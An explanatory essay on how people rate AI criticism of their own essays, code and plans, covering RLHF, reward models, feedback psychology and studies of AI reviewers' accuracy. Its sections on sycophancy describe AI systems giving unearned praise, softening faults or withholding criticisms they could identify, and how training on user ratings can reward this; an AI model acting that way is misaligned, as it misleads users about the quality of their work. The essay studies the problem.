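# How people rate AI criticism of their own work, and what those ratings teach AI systems

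## What a rating of a critique records and where it goes

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to judge their essays, computer code, business plans and arguments. A critique is an answer that assesses a person's work and names faults in it. The companies that run these systems often invite the person to rate the answer, and they use some of the ratings to train later versions, so it matters what a low rating means. Low ratings of critiques are unusually hard to interpret because the criticism may have been wrong, correct but clumsily expressed, or correct but painful to read.

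Suppose a student pastes in a 900-word scholarship essay, due the next morning, and adds that she has worked on it for weeks. She sees two responses side by side, with a prompt to pick the better one. The first makes two criticisms. The essay opens with her giving up engineering because she disliked it but ends with engineering as her ambition, and half of it repeats her CV. The second response only praises the essay, for its honest voice and strong ending, and she picks that one.

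Any of these would produce the same click:

- The criticism was incorrect. Perhaps the middle of the essay explains her change of heart and the model missed it.
- The criticism was correct but no use to her, since she cannot restructure an essay overnight.
- The wording put her off. The first response opened with the worst fault and had no friendly sentence in it.
- Reading it felt bad, whatever its merits.
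- She was thinking about next time, and would sooner come back to a system that answers like the second response.

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to tell five causes apart, and several may have acted together. A company might well care about all five, but a developer who wants to know whether the model gives good criticism needs the first two, and the click doesn't separate them from the rest.

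### Kinds of rating

Some forms of feedback record more than this click does, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response records less, because the rater has nothing to compare the response to. Star ratings and 1–5 scores add degrees, though a single score may mix correctness with helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with human ratings, gives a sample scale on which 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 1 means "incorrect or unhelpful". A student who found the criticism correct but unhelpful has no obvious score to give on that scale.

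Pairwise choices, like the one in the example, hold the person and the request constant, which makes harsh and generous raters easier to compare. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or on an eight-step scale with no tie option. Developers often don't use this extra detail. Lambert notes that projects that collected eight-step answers still reduced them to "A or B" before training on them.

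Survey scales ask about several qualities separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes HelpSteer2, a public dataset whose annotators score each response on separate five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Those scales would separate "wrong" from "useless", but none of them covers how a response felt to read. PRISM, another public dataset, collects more about people's reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes its procedure. Up to four models answer the same opening message, and the participant rates each answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the participant scores the top-rated answer on seven attributes, including factuality and helpfulness, and reports how much each one mattered to the choice. Because only the top-rated answer gets these detailed scores, the student would have rated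 the factuality of the praise but not of the criticism if she had been a participant.

People also react to a critique without filling in a rating form. They close the tab, ask again in other words, or change the draft. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, look for feedback in the messages people send after an answer, and separate its polarity (pleased or displeased) from its content (for example, that the person wanted a clarification). For writing, revision is probably the most informative behaviour. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measured how people revised drafts after AI feedback. Its measures included the number of words added and the normalized edit distance, which is roughly how much the draft changed, adjusted for length. It scored the quality of the writing separately, since heavy revision can make a draft worse.

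Ratings and behaviour can disagree. The student might choose the response that praises her and then delete the paragraphs that repeat her CV, which would suggest that she accepted one of the two criticisms but disliked the response that contained it. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because she might cut the paragraphs just to be safe, or leave a fault she agrees is there because it is late.

### From a click to a changed model

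The usual route from ratings to a different model goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline:

1. The developer stores the student's message together with the response she chose and the response she rejected. Many thousands of such records make up the preference data. Scores can go in too: a developer can pair a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one to the same request.
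2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these records. It takes in a request and a response and puts out a single number, a prediction of how highly people will rate that response.
3. The original model writes responses to a large set of new requests, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the original model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
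4. The developer tests the result, releases it, and often collects new ratings on its answers for another round.

The mathematics of the second step is short. Let r₁ be the reward model's score for the critical response and r₂ its score for the flattering one. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between them into a probability that a person picks the flattering response:

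P(flattering response chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the stored choices. Suppose ten students face this same pair and seven pick the praise. The gap that fits best is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of the praise. The gap is the same whether the seven checked the criticisms and found them mistaken or found them accurate and felt hurt. A real reward model fits many different comparisons at once, so no single gap can be calculated this simply, but the scores still don't include people's reasons.

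By the third step, people no longer rate the critiques. The reward model scores them using whatever features of the text separated chosen from rejected responses earlier, and no one asks the essays' authors for their ratings. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only better in the rater's judgment than the alternative shown.

Developers vary this recipe. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the original model directly on the pairs, and others can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Other AI systems now supply many of the ratings, although, by Lambert's account, leading companies still prize human ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, which cover correctness and safety as well as whether users like the answers. In April 2025, the company added ChatGPT users'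 thumbs ratings to these signals. Ratings can also affect which model people get even when they aren't used for training. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

It matters a lot who rates a critique. An author rating comes from the person whose work the critique assesses, and a non-author rating comes from someone with no stake in the work. The student's thumbs-down is an author rating. If a paid annotator later reads her essay and rates the two responses, that is a non-author rating. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers. The worry is that they will favour answers that please them. Splitting the roles makes long conversations hard to collect, because the person who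 has to write the next message no longer chooses which answer to continue from.

### When a criticism is correct, and who can check

The student's two responses differ in verdict, meaning how favourable each is overall. Validity is whether a criticism is correct, judged by a standard other than the author's opinion, such as a test, a rubric or a panel of experienced readers. A critique has one verdict, but each criticism in it has its own validity. The first response could be right about the contradiction and wrong about the CV, since some scholarship committees may want the achievements spelled out. The verdict doesn't show whether the criticisms are valid, because a harsh critique can be wrong on every point and a warm one can still identify the only fault that matters.

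How easily anyone can establish validity depends on the kind of work, and even more on the kind of criticism.

| Work | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | "This function crashes on an empty list." Run it and see. | "This design will be painful to maintain." Experienced programmers may disagree for years. |
| Reasoning | "Step four does not follow from step three." A careful reader can settle it, and for formal proofs so can software. | "Your second premise is implausible." |
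| Plans | "The costs add up to more than the budget." | "Customers won't pay this price." Only the outcome can show it, and luck blurs the outcome. |
| Writing | "The first and last paragraphs contradict each other." | "The voice is flat." |

All four kinds of work have entries in both columns, but in writing, more of what people care about is in the right-hand column. Where checks exist, developers can do without opinions. Lambert describes preference data for mathematics in which a correct answer is the chosen response and an incorrect one is the rejected response. The same method works for instructions that can be checked mechanically, such as a request for a poem in which every sentence begins with the letter g. For whether the poem is any good, people's preferences stand in for correctness. When an AI system criticizes a user's own poem, the user may well be the only person who ever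 reads the criticism.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to please or agree with the user in ways that make its responses less accurate or candid. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives some cue about a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift damages "epistemic integrity", for instance by leaving out a correction the user needed. Politeness and warmth alone do not meet the third condition.

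In the student's case, the cue is her remark about the weeks of work, and the second response clearly leans towards it. The response is sycophantic if the contradiction is really there, because it left out something she needed to hear. If the essay is as good as the response says, the praise was accurate. We can't tell which is true from her click or from the tone of the response.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a similar test. Its automatic sycophancy classifier checks, among other things, whether the model will "give praise proportional to the merit of ideas" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score the praise in a response, P, and estimate the praise that the situation warrants, W, which rises with the gap between the quality of the contribution and the ability one would expect of that person. Excess praise is max(0,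 P − W). "Great job" suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right but is too much for an engineer who does the same. Unlike the right amount of praise, the validity of a criticism, such as that an essay contradicts itself, does not depend on who did the work.

The formula covers only praise, so a response with no praise scores zero even if it doesn't mention a fatal flaw. Critiques can also involve softening, which is stating a fault as less serious than the model's own assessment implies, and withholding, which is leaving out a fault the model can identify. Both are harder to spot than gushing, because a reader has to know what the model could have written.

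### Judging the work and judging its maker

Someone who asks for the capital of Australia and gets an unexpected answer can look it up, and has usually lost very little. Criticism of an essay often has no answer key, as with the flat voice, so the author can reject it without being plainly mistaken. The essay is also evidence about its author. Vennemeyer and colleagues sort praise by whether its target is the person ("You're brilliant"), the process or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"), and criticism divides the same way. But an author can easily hear a remark about the outcome as a remark about the person. A student told "The argument contradicts itself" may conclude that she cannot write.

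Information like this, which challenges a person's favourable view of themselves, is an ego threat. Leary, Terry and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Concept of Ego Threat in Social and Personality Psychology* that experiments on ego threat usually mix threats to self-esteem with threats to a person's public image or sense of control. The student has no audience, so her public image is probably safe. But given the deadline, bad news may threaten her sense of control, and she could resent it at midnight without thinking any less of her writing.

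Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself favourably, but *Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides and Gregg, 2008) notes that psychologists also use the word for an observed effect, an ongoing process and a personality trait. An author's low rating of a valid criticism is at most an observed effect, and inferring the motive from it could be wrong. *Quantifying self-motives* (Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides, 2011) describes three other motives: the desire to know the truth about oneself, the desire to become better, and self-verification, the desire to have one's existing view of oneself confirmed, even if it is unfavourable. The student may have all four at once. Wanting the truth or wanting to improve would lead her to prefer the first response if its criticisms are sound, while self-enhancement would lead her to prefer the second. Self-verification could favour either response, depending on what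 she already thought of her writing.

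## Predicting when criticism will threaten self-image

The student with the scholarship essay may want the truth, a better essay, reassurance and confirmation of what she already believed. To predict her rating, we need to know which of these a particular critique will make her want most. Most of the relevant psychology concerns feedback from people, and little of it measures anything like a thumbs-down. Researchers have mostly measured whether people performed better afterwards and still enjoyed the task, how they felt, and what they remembered. All of these relate to ratings, though some only loosely.

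### Where feedback sends attention

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, proposed a theory of why feedback sometimes backfires. A "feedback intervention" is their term for telling people something about how they performed a task, and they named the theory feedback intervention theory. Applied to the student, it goes roughly like this:

1. The feedback shows a gap between her work and some standard. She wants an essay that could win the scholarship, and the first response points out a contradiction that might lose it. People steer their behaviour by noticing such gaps and trying to close them.
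2. Her attention is limited, so she can't work on every gap at once. Only the ones she is attending to affect what she does next.
3. The feedback changes what she is attending to. Her attention may go to the details of the task (which sentence about engineering to cut), to her motivation for it (whether to put in three more hours tonight), or to herself (whether she can write at all).
4. The closer her attention gets to herself, the less the feedback is likely to improve the essay.

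In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a shorter restatement, Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons for the last step. Thinking about oneself uses mental resources that the task needs, and it stirs emotions that can interfere. They expect this to do the most harm on complex tasks. On simple ones, attention to the self might even help, much as people often do easy things better with someone watching. If so, self-doubt would do more damage while the student is restructuring her essay than while she is fixing typos. Their data fit this view. Feedback helped more on familiar or simple tasks, which they call ironic because the people who probably need feedback most then benefit least.

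Praise can also turn attention to the self. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback containing praise and destructive criticism each did less for performance than feedback with no cues to the self. But attention to the self isn't the same as ego threat. "You're a gifted writer" and "You can't write" both make a student think about herself, though only the second threatens her self-image.

### Performance, enjoyment and ratings

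Kluger and DeNisi based their theory partly on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covered 23,663 observations and 607 effect sizes, each comparing the performance of people who received feedback with that of people who didn't. On average, people who received feedback scored 0.41 standard deviations higher (d = 0.41). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of those without it. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons, and chance variation between samples can't account for that.

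Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that information about failure and information about success differed, on average, in their effects on performance, so their data don't support the idea that negative feedback caused the harm.

These figures measure how well people did and don't show how they would have rated the feedback. Kluger and DeNisi criticize an influential 1956 review by the psychologist Ammons for treating people's frequent liking of feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. Someone who takes a thumbs-down as evidence that a critique didn't help makes the same mistake in reverse.

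Still, their explanation of the missing difference suggests something about ratings. They think feedback sets off two reactions at once. Let g be the level of performance that the feedback reports minus the level the person was aiming for. Then:

- pleasantness rises with g, so it is high when people beat their standard and low when they miss it;
- arousal rises with |g|, the size of the gap in either direction.

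Say the student is hoping for 7 out of 10. A score of 4 gives g = −3 and a score of 10 gives g = +3. The two scores should stir her up about equally, but the 10 is much more pleasant. Another student who expected a 3 would be pleased with the 4. Kluger and DeNisi report that thoughts about the task increase with |g|, while thoughts about other things increase with g, so good news may let the mind wander. They suggest the two reactions may affect performance differently, which would explain why whether feedback is positive or negative has no simple effect on performance.

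If ratings depend even partly on how pleasant feedback feels, critical verdicts will get lower ratings than favourable ones, even when they improve the work just as much. The same verdict should also get different ratings from people who hoped for different verdicts. Both predictions are inferred from measurements of mood and would need testing on actual ratings.

Because the performance results were puzzling, later researchers looked at motivation. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) pooled 78 studies on whether negative feedback makes people less inclined to do a task for its own sake. Negative feedback lowered this inclination by about 0.37 standard deviations compared with positive feedback, but had no reliable effect compared with neutral feedback or none. So some of the difference may come from praise raising motivation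 rather than criticism lowering it. The student was also choosing between criticism and praise, so her click could reflect her enjoyment of the praise more than her dislike of the criticism.

I wouldn't conclude from this that negative feedback is harmless, and neither do the data.

In the three studies that measured motivation before and after feedback, motivation fell by about 0.4 standard deviations after negative feedback and did not reliably change after neutral feedback or none. Results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find severe harm or a moderate benefit. Beliefs about ability changed more than motivation. People who got negative feedback rated their own competence about 0.9 standard deviations lower than people who got positive feedback. Lower self-rated competence is closer to ego threat than loss of interest is.

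The experimenters in these studies made up all the feedback and decided who would get positive or negative feedback without regard to how anyone had done. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the verdict, because negative feedback wasn't systematically more or less deserved than positive feedback. It also means the studies can't show how people react to criticism they can check and find correct.

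Fong and colleagues concluded that negative feedback is less demotivating when it explains how to improve, when it uses an objective standard instead of a comparison with other people, and when someone gives it in person. When they compared negative feedback with neutral or no feedback, only the effect of giving it in person held under both of their statistical models. In the eight samples where negative feedback was not given in person, it lowered motivation by almost half a standard deviation. AI criticism usually arrives as text on a screen, so this result could matter a good deal, although it comes from few samples.

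### Enjoying praise and believing criticism

Self-enhancement and self-verification both predict that someone who thinks well of her own writing will welcome praise and resist criticism. The predictions differ for someone who thinks badly of her writing. If self-enhancement dominates, she should still prefer praise. A stronger version of the theory predicts that she wants it more than confident people do, because she lacks self-esteem. If self-verification dominates, she should prefer criticism, because it fits what she already believes and makes other people's reactions predictable.

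Decades of experiments gave mixed answers about whether people prefer favourable feedback or feedback that matches their self-view. In 1975 the psychologist Shrauger suggested that the results depended on what researchers measured. He proposed that people's feelings about feedback follow self-enhancement, the desire to be seen favourably, while their judgements of it follow consistency with their self-view. Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) tested this in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* by measuring both in one experiment.

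The researchers recruited 106 undergraduates who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social self-esteem, and later dropped five who had become suspicious. Each student read aloud passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later, the experimenter brought in a handwritten evaluation that the researchers had prepared in advance. It described the student either as socially self-confident or as lacking confidence and anxious around strangers. Half the students then judged the evaluation before filling in a mood checklist, and the other half filled in the checklist first.

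| Average score | High self-esteem, favourable feedback | High self-esteem, unfavourable feedback | Low self-esteem, favourable feedback | Low self-esteem, unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the feedback (5–45) | 32.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Mood (0–89, higher is better) | 67.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 52.0 |
| Liking for the evaluator | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

Students with low self-esteem thought the unfavourable evaluation was more accurate and its author more competent, but it still made them feel worse. Swann and colleagues use the term "crossfire" for this conflict, in which people can accept a criticism and still hate receiving it. They found no sign that favourable feedback improved the mood of students with low self-esteem more than that of other students, which counts against the stronger version of self-enhancement theory.

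Of these measures, liking for the evaluator is probably the closest to a thumbs-up. It was the only one of the nine that overlapped statistically with both the judgements and the moods. Students with high self-esteem liked the favourable evaluator 5.9 points more than the unfavourable one, and those with low self-esteem only about 2.9 points more. A single rating of an AI critique may well mix judgement and mood in the same way.

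The order of the questions also affected mood scores. The favourable and unfavourable groups differed by about 15 points when the mood checklist came first, but by 5 when the accuracy questions came first. Judgements of accuracy didn't depend on the order. Swann and colleagues couldn't tell whether answering the accuracy questions had calmed people down or whether a few minutes' delay had been enough.

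The experiment gives weaker evidence about the students' motives than about their judgements. Two observers watched the speeches and rated the students with high self-esteem as more sociable and self-confident, so the students' views of themselves had some basis in fact. A shy student who accepts that she seems anxious might want her self-view confirmed, or she might have years of evidence for it. Similarly, a confident author who rejects a criticism may be protecting herself or may have good reason for her confidence.

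Another limit is that the "low" group averaged 46 on a scale with a midpoint of 48, so most of these students probably didn't have a very poor opinion of themselves. The feedback was also about their social confidence, which is more personal than an essay. *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* describes an experiment closer to criticism of work, in which 172 people received positive or negative feedback on an anagrams test. The results generally supported a similar model, in which people feel better after positive feedback but judge feedback to be more accurate when it matches their view of themselves.

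### Forgetting the worst of it

Some reactions to criticism only become visible later. Green, Sedikides and Gregg (2008) describe mnemic neglect, people's tendency to remember threatening information about themselves less well than flattering information about themselves or information about someone else. They recount a 2000 experiment in which Sedikides and Green had participants answer plausible personality questions, then gave them feedback that supposedly came from a computerized test. In experiments of this kind, researchers later ask participants, without warning, to recall what they read.

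The feedback describes behaviour. Threatening examples in Sedikides and Green (2009) include being told that an employer wouldn't trust you to meet an important deadline, or that you would hurt someone on purpose for your own benefit. Other statements are positive, concern traits that matter less to people, or describe another person. The statements about another person are an important control, because if people just found negative statements harder to remember, they should forget them equally whoever they were about. Comparing author and non-author ratings of a critique uses the same logic.

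Sedikides and Green think people take in the threatening statements at first but process them superficially, without connecting them to what they already know about themselves, which leaves fewer ways to retrieve them later. In *Mnemic neglect* (2016), Sedikides, Green and colleagues report that the effect appears with realistic feedback and in more minimal set-ups.

Mnemic neglect doesn't occur in every situation. *Mnemic neglect and self-threat* tested whether it depends on how changeable a trait is, because a fault people can correct should threaten them less. Neglect is stronger for traits that are hard to change. It is weaker when people first do a self-affirmation exercise, which makes them feel more secure about themselves.

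In *Get out of my head* (2024), however, 34 people received social feedback during a brain scan and then took a surprise memory test. They remembered feedback that clashed with a person's self-view much better when it was about them than when it was about someone else. Clashing feedback can be a surprising compliment, so this doesn't directly contradict mnemic neglect, but it makes it risky to assume that people forget whatever doesn't suit them.

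The timing of a rating may affect the score. An author who rates a critique straight away has just noticed the worst criticism in it. If she rates it a week later, she may have forgotten that criticism and give a kinder score for that reason alone. She may also forget to fix a fault in the next draft, which would look like disagreement to anyone studying her revisions. A written critique that she can reread should reduce both problems.

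### Predictions about ratings

Critical verdicts will probably lower ratings from authors and non-authors alike. The author-specific drop is how much further they lower ratings among authors. If ego threat contributes to it, the drop should be larger under these conditions:

- The work depends on an ability that the author cares about. A novelist should mind criticism of a chapter more than criticism of a household budget. This follows from the mnemic neglect experiments, where the threatening feedback concerned traits central to people's view of themselves.
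- The author can't change the work, or thinks she lacks the ability to improve it. The experiments were about changeable traits, so applying them to changeable drafts is a guess. A study would also need to ask about usefulness, since criticism of an essay that she has already submitted is less useful as well as more threatening.
- The critique is about the author. "You can't build an argument" should produce a larger drop than "The argument contradicts itself", even if both rest on the same fault.
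- It compares her with other people. "Weaker than most applicants' essays" should be worse than "This doesn't answer the second question".
- It names a fault but gives no way of fixing it. The evidence for this one is shakier, as the benefit of instructions in Fong and colleagues' analysis depended on the statistical model.
- The author expected a better verdict. Researchers could ask authors to score their own work beforehand and see whether the drop grows with the difference between that score and the critique's.

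Feedback intervention theory also predicts that criticism that turns attention to the self will harm the next draft most when the author is inexperienced and the task is complex. She might still rate that criticism highly, so a study should score the drafts separately from the ratings.

Self-enhancement and self-verification come apart only among authors who think badly of their work. Going by the results of Swann and colleagues, the answer should depend on the question:

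| Question to the author | Author who thinks well of her writing | Author who thinks badly of her writing |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel after reading this? | Better after praise | Better after praise |
| How accurate is it? | Praise scores higher | Criticism scores higher |
| Thumbs up or thumbs down? | Praise wins clearly | Praise wins by less |

Authors who think badly of their writing would also call the praise more accurate if self-enhancement governed every answer, and would give the criticism a thumbs-up if self-verification did. A fair test has to compare essays that independent readers scored as similar in quality. Otherwise, authors with a low opinion of their writing may find the criticism more accurate simply because their essays have more flaws.

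## Ruling out other reasons for a low rating

Those predictions are about criticism that threatens an author's view of herself, but an author who felt no threat could still have good reason to give a critique a low rating. If the response was wrong that the student had contradicted herself, a thumbs-down is the most accurate rating she could give. Before blaming a low rating on self-protection, we need to consider four explanations that are more charitable to the author: the criticism was wrong or generic, it missed what she was trying to do, its tone was disrespectful, or she had good grounds to trust her own judgement over the critic's.

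### The criticism is wrong or generic

To find out how often AI criticism is wrong, researchers can ask experts with no stake in the work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' peer reviewers and from three AI models, which could read each manuscript and its supplementary files and code. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance. If they considered it at all significant, they judged whether the critic had given enough evidence.

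| Critic | Correct and clear | Also significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more, although in the last column only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically reliable. Roughly one AI criticism in six was wrong or unclear. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms each, so if mistakes occur independently, around half of reviews that length contain at least one. An author who gives a whole review a low rating because of one plain mistake may be harsh but isn't necessarily defensive.

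Authors are also better than other readers at spotting some mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-pollution paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper had a calibration procedure for that bias, with its own equation. Of the scientists' 260 comments on the weaknesses of AI reviewers, 37 were about this kind of mistake, where the AI said something was missing that was in the paper. Whoever wrote the equation would notice the mistake at once, while a non-author skimming the paper might not. Authors could therefore rate critical responses lower than non-authors do because they catch more errors, and in the ratings this would look the same as a drop caused by ego threat.

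Expert judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. They agreed about correctness 86% of the time, but most criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. They agreed about significance only 60% of the time. When an author disagrees with one expert, the point may be one on which experts also disagree.

Some criticism is too generic to be right or wrong. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) examined 292 comments on code changes that GPT-4 Turbo had made and human reviewers had not. They judged 115 meaningful, 68 not meaningful and 86 generic, and left 23 unevaluated. A comment such as "Consider improving the error handling" fits almost any program, and a developer who ignores it loses very little. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and saw only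 one file at a time, so I wouldn't apply those proportions to current systems. Vague criticism has persisted since that model, though. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Sheng (2025) found that Gemini's reflections on 246 research articles were consistent but hardly insightful, and 24 of the comments that Kim and colleagues collected contained complaints about vague or wordy AI reviews.

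AI systems can be too generous when they judge critiques, although using them would be cheaper. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants on 90 student answers about programming. Three researchers scored the model's feedback higher on average, although one assistant often gave the best feedback. An AI judge scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did. Kim and colleagues' automated benchmark gives GPT-5.2 a score of 88.9% for criticisms that are correct, significant and well evidenced, while the scientists gave it 60.0%. Differences in set-up may account for some of that gap.

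Mistakes in the criticism probably can't explain most low ratings when the criticism is this good. If authors rejected 40 of every 100 AI criticisms, at most about 16 of those rejections could be due to mistakes. Mistakes may now be rarer, because newer models have replaced all three that the scientists judged. A lack of human agreement is also a poor reason to reject a criticism, since AI criticisms that no human reader raised were correct 82% of the time, against 84% for the others. But these models had full access to the files and were told to cite evidence, so a chatbot that sees only a pasted essay may do worse.

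### It misses what the author was trying to do

A criticism can describe the work accurately but hold it to standards meant for a different kind of work. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper from CERN for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who judged this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internal and nobody expects authors to publish them. The weakness that scientists mentioned most often in their comments was ignorance of a field's norms (54 of 260), followed by demands that were too harsh or out of scope (46). The student could make the same complaint about the CV criticism if the scholarship committee had asked applicants to list their achievements.

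Software projects offer a record of what authors say when they reject AI criticism. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments that AI tools had left on proposed code changes in 341 projects. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. To find out what had happened to the others, the researchers read 470 discussions in which the author of the change had replied to an unresolved comment. These were some of the replies:

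- In 112 discussions, the author said the code was like that on purpose. One team, for instance, wanted the program to raise an error where the AI had suggested handling a missing value.
- In 67, the author said the comment was incorrect.
- In 12, the author pointed out that the code already dealt with the problem.
- In 11, the author dismissed the comment as worthless, in one case with the remark that gave the paper its title.
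- In 114, the author had accepted the comment and just hadn't marked it as resolved.

So almost a quarter of these apparent rejections were acceptances, which is a good reason not to treat an ignored comment as a thumbs-down. Convenience also mattered, since developers acted on about 76% of comments that included replacement code and 65% of those that didn't.

These explanations come from the authors themselves, and a defensive author might also claim that a choice was deliberate. Experienced contributors gave this kind of reason in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for less experienced ones. That fits the view that the explanations are true, since people who know a project well should know which of its odd features are deliberate, but they may also be the most attached to it. Only about 7% of unresolved comments had received any reply, so authors could have had quite different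 reasons for the rejections they didn't explain.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers reported the same problem, incorrect feedback caused by the AI not knowing unwritten facts about the project. Giving the AI more documents won't supply that knowledge, so someone has to state the aim.

### The tone is disrespectful

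A student who gives a valid criticism a thumbs-down may accept the criticism but object to contemptuous wording, such as "Did you even reread this?" Unlike ego threat, disrespect is visible to a bystander with nothing at stake. It is also a fair reason for a low rating. The researchers' rubric for the programming feedback has five criteria, including identifying a flaw, giving guidance and using an appropriate conversational tone.

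There is less evidence about the tone of AI criticism than about its accuracy. In the *Level Up!* study, developers sometimes stepped in between the AI's comments and the people receiving them, partly to reduce social tension. This suggests that tone or its social effects cause some problems in practice.

In another case, tone seems an unlikely explanation. The machine-learning conference ICLR used an AI tool in its 2025 review cycle to suggest improvements to vague or unprofessional reviews. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received these suggestions. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of a paper. The example message that the researchers reproduce is polite. It thanks the reviewer and calls one of the reviewer's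 points helpful. The reviewers may have been protecting their authority, or they may have reasonably thought that an expert who had studied the paper knew better than the tool.

### The author has good grounds to doubt the critic

Suppose an author is 80% sure that her work is good and 70% sure that the critic is reliable. Reliable critics reach the right verdict 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The critic's verdict is negative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells her how much to trust the critic now:

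1. A reliable critic could give a negative verdict because the work is bad and the critic noticed (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), or because the work is good and the critic slipped up (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). Together these make 0.26.
2. An unreliable critic gives a negative verdict with probability 0.5.
3. Weighting each by how likely that kind of critic is gives 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.182 for reliable and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for unreliable.
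4. The chance that the critic is reliable is now 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.15), or about 55%.

A positive verdict would have raised it to 0.518 / (0.518 + 0.15), or about 78%. Neither calculation includes a wish to feel good. She expected a reliable critic to like the work, so a critic who doesn't like it looks less reliable to her.

A reader who has no idea whether the work is good starts with a 50% chance that it is. This reader expects a negative verdict half the time, whether or not the critic is reliable. The reader therefore learns nothing about the critic from the verdict, and their trust in the critic stays at 70%.

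| After the verdict | Author, 80% sure the work is good | Reader, 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the critic, negative verdict | 55% | 70% |
| Trust in the critic, positive verdict | 78% | 70% |
| Chance that a negative verdict is right | 47% | 78% |
| Chance that a positive verdict is right | 93% | 78% |

Even if both people rated accuracy honestly and neither was protecting their self-image, the author would score the negative verdict far below the positive one, while the reader would score them the same. The obvious test for ego threat is to compare authors with non-authors, but reasonable doubt predicts the same result, so it is harder to rule out than a bad tone or a plain mistake.

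In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro modelled news consumers who care only about the truth but can't directly observe how accurate a newspaper is. They have to judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. If a newspaper announces cold fusion, a reader who thinks it very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper has poor information. Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the same reasoning to a well-known 1979 experiment, in which people found studies of the death penalty more convincing and better done when the results matched their own views. An unbiased Bayesian would do the same, although the experiment is commonly cited as evidence of biased reasoning.

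In their model, readers rely less on prior beliefs when they later learn the truth. Reasonable doubt should likewise have little effect on ratings of a criticism like "this function crashes on an empty list", which the author can test in seconds, and much more on ratings of one like "the voice is flat".

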